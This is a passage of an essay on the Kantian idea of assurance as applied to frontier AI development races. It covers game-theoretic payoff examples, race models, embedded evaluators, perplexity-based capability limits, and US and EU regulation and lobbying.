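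The same concern could lead A to give B a method for detecting dangerous behaviour in models, even though A paid for the research and B might use the method to catch up. A might also offer free security work to hospitals that can't afford any. These are duties of virtue, so A's people have a good deal of discretion in fulfilling them. No rule sets how many weeks they must wait or how much revenue they must give up. If B uses the month to take A's customers, A's people may reasonably decide not to wait next time.

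A shouldn't, however, treat the duties it owes as a matter of right as if they were duties of virtue. If A describes all its safety work as a sacrifice for humanity, cutting back will seem natural once B has made the sacrifice too great. That may be fair for a delayed release or a gift of research. But reasonable care requires some tests, and A owes these to the people they protect, much as you still owe your neighbour the money for her bicycle on Friday if somebody else in the street has stopped paying his debts.

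## Third check: whether rivals have given assurance

If A's safety work needs more time, A owes it to the public to delay its training run, whatever B has promised. B's promises matter for restraint that A doesn't owe anyone, such as waiting three more months so that neither company feels pressed to hurry. A's directors might agree to wait if B did the same. If they hear that B's chief executive has told a conference that B is in no rush, they have to decide how far to rely on that remark.

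### Expecting, checking and enforcing

The remark gives A a reason to expect that B will wait. A may have better reasons, for instance that B is short of chips or has waited before. But B hasn't promised to wait, so it can start its run tomorrow without breaking its word.

B would give A more assurance if it published a promise not to start before 1 March and let outside inspectors read its training logs. A would then learn of an early start within days, instead of when B's model went on sale.

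Public enforcement goes further still. Under a law that covers both companies, an agency could inspect them, order either one to stop a run, and take it to court if it refused.

Only public enforcement meets Kant's standard, because he says that assurance must come from a will that binds everyone and has power behind it. B chose to make its pledge and can choose to withdraw it or send the inspectors home. If B starts early, the inspectors can report it, but A lacks the recourse that Ripstein considers central to assurance and can only start early itself. A court could order B to stop, or to keep the finished model off the market for a period equal to its head start.

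The companies also need a judge to decide what counts as a breach. If B starts a long computation on 1 February and calls it an update to an old model, A will still call it a new training run. The inspectors can describe what the computers are doing, but they have no authority to settle the dispute.

Two companies in the same country could try to get assurance by signing a contract. Courts enforce contracts, so a binding agreement to wait would come close to meeting Kant's standard for A and B. In the United States, however, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when this would demonstrably help. An agreement between competitors to delay their products looks more suspicious than joint testing, so A couldn't be confident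 that a court would uphold it. The contract also wouldn't bind a third developer, which might overtake both, and companies in rival countries would have no common court to enforce it.

Weaker forms of assurance are still useful. A well-founded expectation that rivals will hold back can make waiting a sensible risk, even though no developer is obliged to wait. Inspection can prevent races that start because one side wrongly believes the other has already begun. Inspectors who have spent a year inside the companies will also have a better idea of what a workable law should require.

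A pledge also changes A's own position. Kant forbids states at war to use methods that would destroy the trust a later peace needs. By analogy, if A promised to wait only so that B would wait, A would be doing something worse than changing its mind. Nobody could make A keep the promise, but breaking it would give B less reason to believe the next proposal for a common rule.

### An illustration with numbers

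Suppose, for illustration, that A and B each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 4 if both choose restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers stand for whatever the directors care about, and they leave out the risk to the public.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will show restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. If A thinks the chance is 50%, racing is better, at 2.5 against 2 for restraint. If inspectors' reports then raise A's estimate to 80%, restraint is better, at 3.2 against 2.8 for racing.

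Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. The expected value of racing is then 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraining for every possible value of *p*. Even if A were certain that B would restrain, it would get 5 by racing and 4 by restraining, so no amount of confidence in B would make restraint the better choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the industry.

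A penalty can change the answer. Suppose a law fines companies that race, and the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is 2.

| What A does | A's payoff if B restrains | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Races, when racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Races, when racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Races, when racing alone pays 5, with an expected penalty of 2 | 3 | 0 |

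With the penalty, if B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 either way. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing whatever B does, so A doesn't need to guess B's choice. A fine of 4 is enough if officials catch half of all violations, but it has to be 20 if they catch only one in ten.

Inspection can work without a fine if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose racing alone is still worth 5, and A restrains until inspectors report that B has raced, then races in every later round. B gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 2 in each later round. Cheating therefore brings B no net gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. But if a single training run might settle the race, A may have no later round to respond in.

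These calculations are about what is prudent for A, whereas Kant's claim is about what A owes B. If A is 95% sure that B will hold back, restraint is the better bet in the first version of the example, but A doesn't owe B restraint as a matter of right, because B remains free to start tomorrow. Conversely, suppose a law forbids early runs and the courts act on every detected violation, but violations are hard to detect, so the expected penalty is only 0.5. Racing alone then yields 4.5, and a company that considered only its profits would break the law whenever it trusted its rival to obey. A would still have to obey. Because it has recourse against B, it can't cite missing assurance merely because cheating is profitable.

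Kant also cares who imposes the penalty. A company that made most of the world's AI chips could threaten to stop supplying any developer that started early, and the threat might produce the payoffs in the last row of the table. Developer A would be prudent to comply. But the chip maker is another private party with its own purposes, so A would be in much the same position as Marta when she gives way to Josef's dogs.

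### What race models assume and find

Researchers have built more elaborate versions of this example for at least a decade. An early one was *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first formal model of a race to the bottom in the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Competitive pressure leads them to skimp on safety, and the danger increases when they know too much about one another's progress. In this model, a competitor's loss from a disaster can never exceed the value of winning.

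Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled developers who choose whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. The first to finish a set number of rounds wins a large prize, but a disaster can wipe out the gains of those who skip precautions. When skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, developers as a group do better with precautions if the risk of disaster is above a third. Without regulation, however, they tend to adopt precautions only if the risk is above about 78%. Between those figures, they need regulation to reach the outcome that is better for them all. The model counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so if it included harm to the public, regulation would presumably be justified at lower risks too.

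The same model has a rough equivalent of inspection, in which careless developers may be found out and then sell nothing that round. With the paper's values, a 50% chance of exposure halves what a careless developer earns per round against a careful one, from 2.4 to 1.2. But exposure doesn't reduce the final prize, which is worth about 150 per round to the careless developer when it is a hundred rounds away. So exposure can deter carelessness strongly in a long race but hardly at all in a short one. This assumes that a careless winner keeps the prize, which an enforced law could change.

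Cimpeanu and colleagues also found that unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. They suggest that regulators might influence a whole industry by focusing on a few companies.

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Their model has two states, each of which chooses once whether to race or pause. Pausing is completely safe, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. The states' choices depend on how far one is ahead, how much winning matters, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Four situations can result:

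- In Safe Harmony, both pause, because racing offers too little to justify the risk.
- In Trust, each would rather pause if the other does, but neither wants to pause alone. The first version of the example above has this structure.
- In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's advantage more than it fears a catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to overtake.

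Two thresholds separate these situations. Let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe, with the benefit of a safe win set at 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. Finally, *k* is (1 − *s*) divided by the level of technological uncertainty. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

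*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*k*)) × *q* − 1

and it will pause even if the rival races if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*k* − 1) × *q* − 1.

When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and the uncertainty level is 0.1, which is low in this model, the formulas give thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If one state instead has a lead that makes it 88% likely to win when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

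The model seems to imply that the states need different kinds of assurance in different situations. In Safe Harmony, an expectation is enough. In Trust, a pledge that inspectors can verify may be enough, since neither state wants to break it while the other keeps it. In the other two situations, at least one state gains by cheating, so if the choice is made only once, a pledge needs a penalty for breaking it.

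The model treats each state as a single actor that knows how bad a catastrophe would be, and it assumes that the race ends when one side wins. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

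They conclude only that a moratorium can be in a state's interest and that the conditions for one may be closer than people assume. As evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. Events in September 2026 suggest otherwise. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

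Even Safe Harmony would not give either state assurance in Kant's sense. Each pauses because of its own estimate of the danger rather than any obligation to the other, and it might race if a new estimate came out lower.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that companies must improve AI models more slowly, and he proposed three steps. Each leading company would admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

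Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals. That commitment requires it to let evaluators in, but not to keep to any particular pace. Limits on speed belong to the second step, which Amodei says requires coordination across the industry. He adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, which tests AI systems and investigates incidents, and would have much the same access as employees. Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. A rival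 would learn much more from this than from a press release. But the company still decides what to claim, so B's evaluators can truthfully report that B keeps its promises even if it has promised very little.

If a company breaks a commitment, the evaluators can expose it, but they cannot halt a training run. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, so the comparison will fit properly only if governments take over the scheme. He does ask governments to require the scheme of the other leading companies.

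OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that he agreed about pacing and that his company would also admit evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man fully endorsed the plan.

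Altman's reply gives competitors more assurance than Musk's. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI keeps Altman's promise, although, like Anthropic's commitment, it concerned access, not speed. Musk promised nothing, and his remark about research should, if anything, make rivals less inclined to expect xAI to slow down.

Anthropic has since carried out its commitment. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access there since mid-October. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation and described further voluntary steps that he hopes to formalise over time, including a delay to Anthropic's next model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Rivals can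 therefore see what Anthropic is doing this winter, but they can't rely on it to continue next summer.

Diario TI also reports that Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public. Kant reasons instead from what the parties may demand of one another, but he also arrives at rules that cover everybody.

In the meantime, Amodei relies partly on example. He hopes for what he calls a Race to the Top, in which companies copy responsible practices because recruits and customers reward them. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races toward superintelligence to set the standard also induces others to race. Amodei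 concedes part of this, saying that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Even where example works, it gives rivals only an expectation rather than assurance, because a company that adopts a practice to attract engineers may drop it when engineers stop asking about it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Kant's argument supports Karpf's doubt and does not depend on anyone being insincere. If one company sets the pace, it does so unilaterally, and the others have no duty of right to follow.

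### Perplexity as a common limit

Companies that agree to limit their progress need a way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

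Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, the models have gone from choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens to fewer than 2.3. Though the numerical change is small, he says a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

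Pachocki proposes that developers commit to not crossing a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he set no first limit or date, so the proposal does not yet bind any developer, including OpenAI.

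Pachocki himself names four weaknesses:

- Developers train and test their models on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made outside pretraining, the first stage of training on a very large body of data. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
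- Nobody knows the lowest score that a model could reach. Close to that floor, small improvements in the score will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

For a rival that wants assurance, the most serious problem is probably that the score doesn't cover work outside pretraining. B could keep its score at 0.70, as agreed, and still pull ahead by putting all its effort into teaching the model to reason better, unless the other measurements in the agreement caught this. The unknown floor would also make it hard to choose the right limit just where a mistake would matter most.

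Comparing scores may be an easier problem to solve. Pachocki believes that developers could find a way if they made transparency a goal. An independent body might run every developer's model on the same secret text. OpenAI currently measures its scores on its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also told people not to directly compare different laboratories' scores.

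The usual alternative to limiting perplexity is to limit the computing power developers use for training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would catch many of those gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

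Publishing the scores may also make the race more dangerous. Pachocki acknowledges that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in the 2016 model such knowledge increased the danger. A company that discovers it is only slightly behind may decide to hurry. To trust a pledge, A needs to know whether B has stayed within the limit, not how close B is to the next breakthrough. Embedded evaluators could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a model has crossed the limit.

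### Altman and Brockman on shared limits

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for common standards, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises. The first is that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, though these may change over time. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI thinks perplexity, together with other evaluations, is the most promising basis for the thresholds.

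These principles don't yet bind OpenAI or anyone else to a particular limit. InfoCom points out that the statement leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments might play. Until somebody settles this, an evaluator has no specific limit to check against, and a company that goes too far faces no set consequence. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

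The statement describes missing assurance quite exactly. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It wants common standards partly so that companies that take more precautions don't fall behind for doing so. On Kant's argument, this is a fair complaint about restraint that goes beyond what public safety requires, but it would be a poor excuse for taking less care of the public.

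OpenAI also says it would rather forgo superintelligence than give up human control over the future to build it. It thinks every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment, but as NDTV Profit reports it, OpenAI's commitment does not depend on theirs. That fits the second check, because most of the people who would lose control are not OpenAI's competitors and have no AI development of their own to stop. But the commitment gives rivals only weak assurance, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether building a particular model gave up human control, and a rival that disagreed would have nobody to appeal to.

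## Fourth check: whether a developer is helping to build enforceable law

A rival has no authority to appeal to yet, but the companies could help to create one, and most of them now say they want it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for limits or regulation in the same week. They also observe that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

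A company commits itself to very little by saying it wants common rules of some kind. To judge whether A is helping to build enforceable governance, we need to know whether the rules it supports would give anyone assurance, and what A does to bring them about.

### Three questions about a proposal

Each institution missing from Marta and Josef's valley suggests a question about a proposal for governing AI. Ripstein doesn't apply his account to AI, so the questions are an inference from it:

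1. Who makes the rule, and whom does it bind?
2. Who checks that developers follow it, and who acts if they don't?
3. Who settles disputes about what it requires?

Suppose a rule forbids companies from training models above a certain danger level without approved safeguards. If a trade association sets the level, a developer that never joined can ignore it. If an agency sets the level but has to rely on A's own account of what its model can do, A is policing itself. And if A's engineers and the agency's disagree about whether a model has crossed the level, a court has to decide, because otherwise one side would be judging its own case. Kant's argument requires all three institutions, so a good answer to one question can't make up for a missing answer to another.

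### Harm that nobody can repair

Ripstein explains assurance mainly through the power of courts to restore what someone has lost, or its value. That works for Marta's barley, but not if a model helps somebody spread a lethal virus. It also works badly for stolen model weights, since a court can punish the thief but may never find all the copies.

Ripstein's account also suggests, though he doesn't draw this conclusion himself, that a public authority has to act before harm occurs when a remedy can't restore what people would lose. In such cases, the prospect of a remedy gives them little assurance. The authority might inspect a developer's safeguards, set conditions for a training run, or order the developer to stop.

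Judges already act before harm is done in some private disputes. If your neighbour is about to fell an ancient oak because he thinks it stands on his land, you can ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids him to touch the tree until the court has settled the boundary. The judge acts early because money wouldn't replace the oak. A power to suspend a training run would extend this idea to dangers that threaten many people who don't know about them and so can't go to court themselves.

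The requirement covers only harm that nobody can repair. If A's accounting software gets a customer's tax bill wrong, the customer can recover the money, and making A ask permission before selling the software would achieve little.

Acting early also has dangers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, points out that a new company may run out of capital while it waits for an assessor or appeals against a refusal. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warns that a government with wide discretion to shut down models might use it against companies whose models produce content it dislikes. The institute wants officials to argue for any shutdown before a judge, under a clear threshold. As an example of a threshold, it cites a draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers, which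 defines catastrophic risk as materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

A threshold like this gives a court something definite to apply. The judge would still have to estimate what a model that hasn't yet hurt anybody might do, and experts would disagree. But that is a reason to have a judge who can hear both sides within days, rather than leave the estimate to the developer or the president.

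### The accord, the laws and the bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories accept that lawmakers or regulators might later make these commitments compulsory. Until they do, a company that dismissed its auditor might face complaints that it had misled the public, but nobody could use the accord to make it hire another.

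The European Union has gone much further. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the companies that provide these models, test the models, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. But the duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market. They may not apply to a model that a laboratory in California uses only for its own research, even though the model could be dangerous before anyone sells it.

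In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a series of state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. Illinois's law, SB 315, also requires safety audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't.

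California has focused partly on auditors. SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. An early version would also have helped developers of certified models defend themselves against injury lawsuits, which would have removed part of the remedy on which Kantian assurance depends. Crowell & Moring report that California enacted laws in October 2026 creating a process for validating AI auditors.

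Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As Amuse on X summarises the bill, large developers would publish a safety framework and have auditors check every year that they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would judge whether following the framework as written would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, check only whether a company keeps the promises it chose to make.

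Amodei proposed something stronger on 30 November. He calls it "an early outline", so it has principles instead of clauses. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), its main elements are these:

- Companies would assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
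- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- For roughly 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more powerful new model to improve its successors. The agency could extend this period, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- A company couldn't train or deploy models beyond a given level of capability without appropriate safeguards. An agency would set the levels. Amodei prefers this to a limit on the computing power that companies devote to making models more capable.

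The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to "a defined administrative process", as Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises it. States could still set stricter rules, and a company that complied would remain liable for damage.

The table applies the three questions, along with the requirement about irreparable harm.

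| Measure | Who makes the rule, and for whom? | Who checks and enforces it? | Who settles disputes? | Can anyone act before harm occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | The president and six companies, for those six | Auditors that the companies engage; the accord sets no penalties | Nobody with authority over the companies | Only the company itself |
| EU powers over general-purpose models (since 2 August 2026) | The EU's legislature, for companies that put such models on its market | The European Commission, which can impose fines | The EU's courts | Yes, but mainly once a model is on the market |
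| Illinois law (SB 315) | The state legislature, for developers of advanced models | Auditors check; enforcement falls to the state | The courts | An audit may reveal a weakness early |
| California's auditor laws (October 2026) | The state legislature, for auditors | A state process validates the auditors | The courts | Only indirectly, through better audits |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The state legislature, for large developers | The attorney general, who can seek penalties | The courts | Published plans may reveal a weakness early |
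| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress, with heavier duties for larger developers | Licensed verifiers and the Department of Commerce | Administrative review, then the courts | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | Congress, for frontier developers | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | An administrative process that he leaves to be defined | Yes, including before training |

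Of the measures already in force, only the EU's has a full answer to all three questions. Amodei's outline would do most to prevent irreparable harm, but it provides little for disputes, given that it includes a power to stop a company's main activity. A first improvement could be to add the right to a prompt hearing before a judge.

None of these measures would give A assurance about a developer in a rival country, except where both sell their models in the EU. Even a perfect American statute would have this limit, but it could help a later treaty, because a government can hardly promise another government to restrain developers it has no legal power to restrain.

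### Why a pact between companies is not law

If the legislature is slow, A and B might write the rules themselves. They could agree on a danger level, hire inspectors and pay a fine to charity for each breach. This would be better than nothing for the people their models endanger, but it wouldn't be public law.

Ripstein explains that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it. Developer A can give the association power to fine A, because A may decide what to do with its own money, but it can't give the association power to bind developer C, because A never had any power over C. The same holds if ninety companies sign and C alone refuses.

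In *Theory and Practice*, Kant distinguishes a civil constitution from most other associations, which people form to pursue an end they happen to share, such as insuring ships. A civil constitution unites people who can't avoid influencing one another, whatever their ends, and Kant writes that "an individual will cannot legislate for a commonwealth". So an excellent purpose doesn't give the pact authority over C.

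Four AI subscribers made a similar complaint in a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which reduced what subscribers get for their money. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they rely mainly on the day Amodei published his first essay and the heads of the other three companies responded in agreement, and they trace the coordination back to *Pacing the Frontier*. These are allegations, and the plaintiffs will have to show that a public essay and some approving posts amounted to an agreement.

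The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company that slows down on its own, and Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation either.

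American competition law makes much the same distinctions. A company may choose its own pace. Competitors may also petition the government together, even for a law that would hurt other competitors, under a doctrine the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s. They may often share safety findings or write technical standards, though courts can examine the effects. Agreeing to hold back products is much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful, and left such claims to Congress.

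Competition law exists to protect buyers, while Kant was concerned with who has authority over whom. But both would allow A and B to ask for a rule together, though not to impose one themselves.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The accord makes the question more pressing because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring also think may raise antitrust concerns. A waiver would let the companies talk without fear of being sued, but it wouldn't turn what they agreed into law for C. A legislature, or an agency it had empowered, would have to adopt the standard, preferably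 after hearing from C and the public.

### What a developer can do

A can't make law, so this check covers what A does to help establish it. Four kinds of conduct count as help, and A can begin all of them before any statute passes.

A developer can publish evidence that helps legislators decide how much testing to require and where to set thresholds, since developers hold most of the relevant results. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the law require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A company could do both voluntarily. Reports of failed tests and near misses are more valuable than reports of success, because legislators learn more from them and because a company that only wanted good publicity would leave them out.

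A can accept inspection. Inspectors that A chooses and can dismiss are a start, but A does more if it lets them report to a public body or agrees to inspectors someone else chooses.

A can support binding rules that burden it, but a rule can be expensive for A and still profitable. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. If A has revenue of $10 billion, it pays 0.2% of that, while a new competitor with revenue of $40 million pays half of its revenue. A may then gain more from losing the competitor than it spends on compliance. So the best evidence that A is helping to build enforceable law is its support for a rule that takes away an advantage it has over others. Amodei's waiting period is a fairly good example. It would most disadvantage a company whose new models are exceptionally useful for research, and Anthropic presumably expects to be one. Amodei also wants to preserve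 liability and stricter state rules, which expose Anthropic to costs that a company seeking only protection would want to avoid.

Finally, A can stop opposing such rules. It doesn't have to support every bill. Marta could object to a court that met only once a decade, and A may object that a bill would measure the wrong thing or endanger trade secrets. But a willing person has to be ready to accept a fair arrangement she would not have chosen. If A has said for five years that it favours regulation, but has found a fatal flaw in each bill that had a chance of passing, its general statements deserve little weight.

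### Lobbying and publicity

A company that writes to a legislator usually wants something for itself, and Kant doesn't treat self-interest as disqualifying. In *Theory and Practice*, he calls the freedom of the pen the only safeguard of the people's rights. A ruler who means no injustice may still make mistakes or fail to foresee what a law will do, so citizens must be free to say publicly where they think a law goes wrong, though they have to obey it in the meantime.

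This freedom clearly covers an engineer at A who publishes an essay about evaluation methods. It covers A itself less clearly if, as Williams argues, corporations have no innate right. A Kantian could then let the state require companies to disclose whatever they send to legislators, as a condition on the powers that the law gave them. The US constitution protects companies' speech more than this argument would require. A private meeting with a senator's staff is also a poor example of the freedom of the pen, because those who disagree can't read what the company said and answer it.

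In an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant offers a test that fits lobbying better. Actions that affect other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, the principle on which a person acts, is incompatible with being made public. He has in mind a plan that would fail if announced, because everyone would resist it.

Suppose A plans to call for strict rules in speeches to win the public's trust, while its lobbyists ask Congress to weaken those rules. If A announced this plan, it would lose that trust, so the plan fails the test. The test applies to the plan, not to each document, so a plan that keeps some documents confidential can pass. For example, A can send legislators a confidential first draft if it could say openly that it was doing so and why. Keeping the details of a security weakness secret can also pass.

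Kant adds that a plan isn't right merely because it can be made public, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide what he intends. A dominant company could openly favour rules that only it can afford to follow, and still get them adopted.

The evidence on what the companies ask for in private is patchy. Those that lobby Congress have to disclose how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. What has come out shows a mixed picture:

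- **Anthropic.** It backed the California, New York and Illinois transparency bills, by The Decoder's account. In October 2026 a federal bill that it had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its senior lobbyists promised revisions. UA.News, citing Semafor, say that these concerned whether federal rules would override state law. A month later Amodei wrote that federal rules should be a floor for the states.
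- **OpenAI.** Its chief of global affairs called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). Its lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act at about that time, as Amuse on X report from the Washington Examiner. Yet its statement of 30 November left enforcement and the role of governments open, as UA.News also note.

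Anthropic's public position now looks more generous to the states than its draft may have been. The company may have changed its position in response to criticism, which is how Kant thought publicity should work, or it may have said in public what it wasn't ready to put in a bill. Its next draft will help show which. OpenAI's lobbying seems more definite than its statement, since the FRONTIER Act does specify who licenses the verifiers and who can restrict a model. Companies are usually suspected of the reverse, although a company that backs some provisions of a bill may also be trying to soften others. Both companies could remove much of the doubt by publishing the amendments they propose.

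### Support that costs nothing

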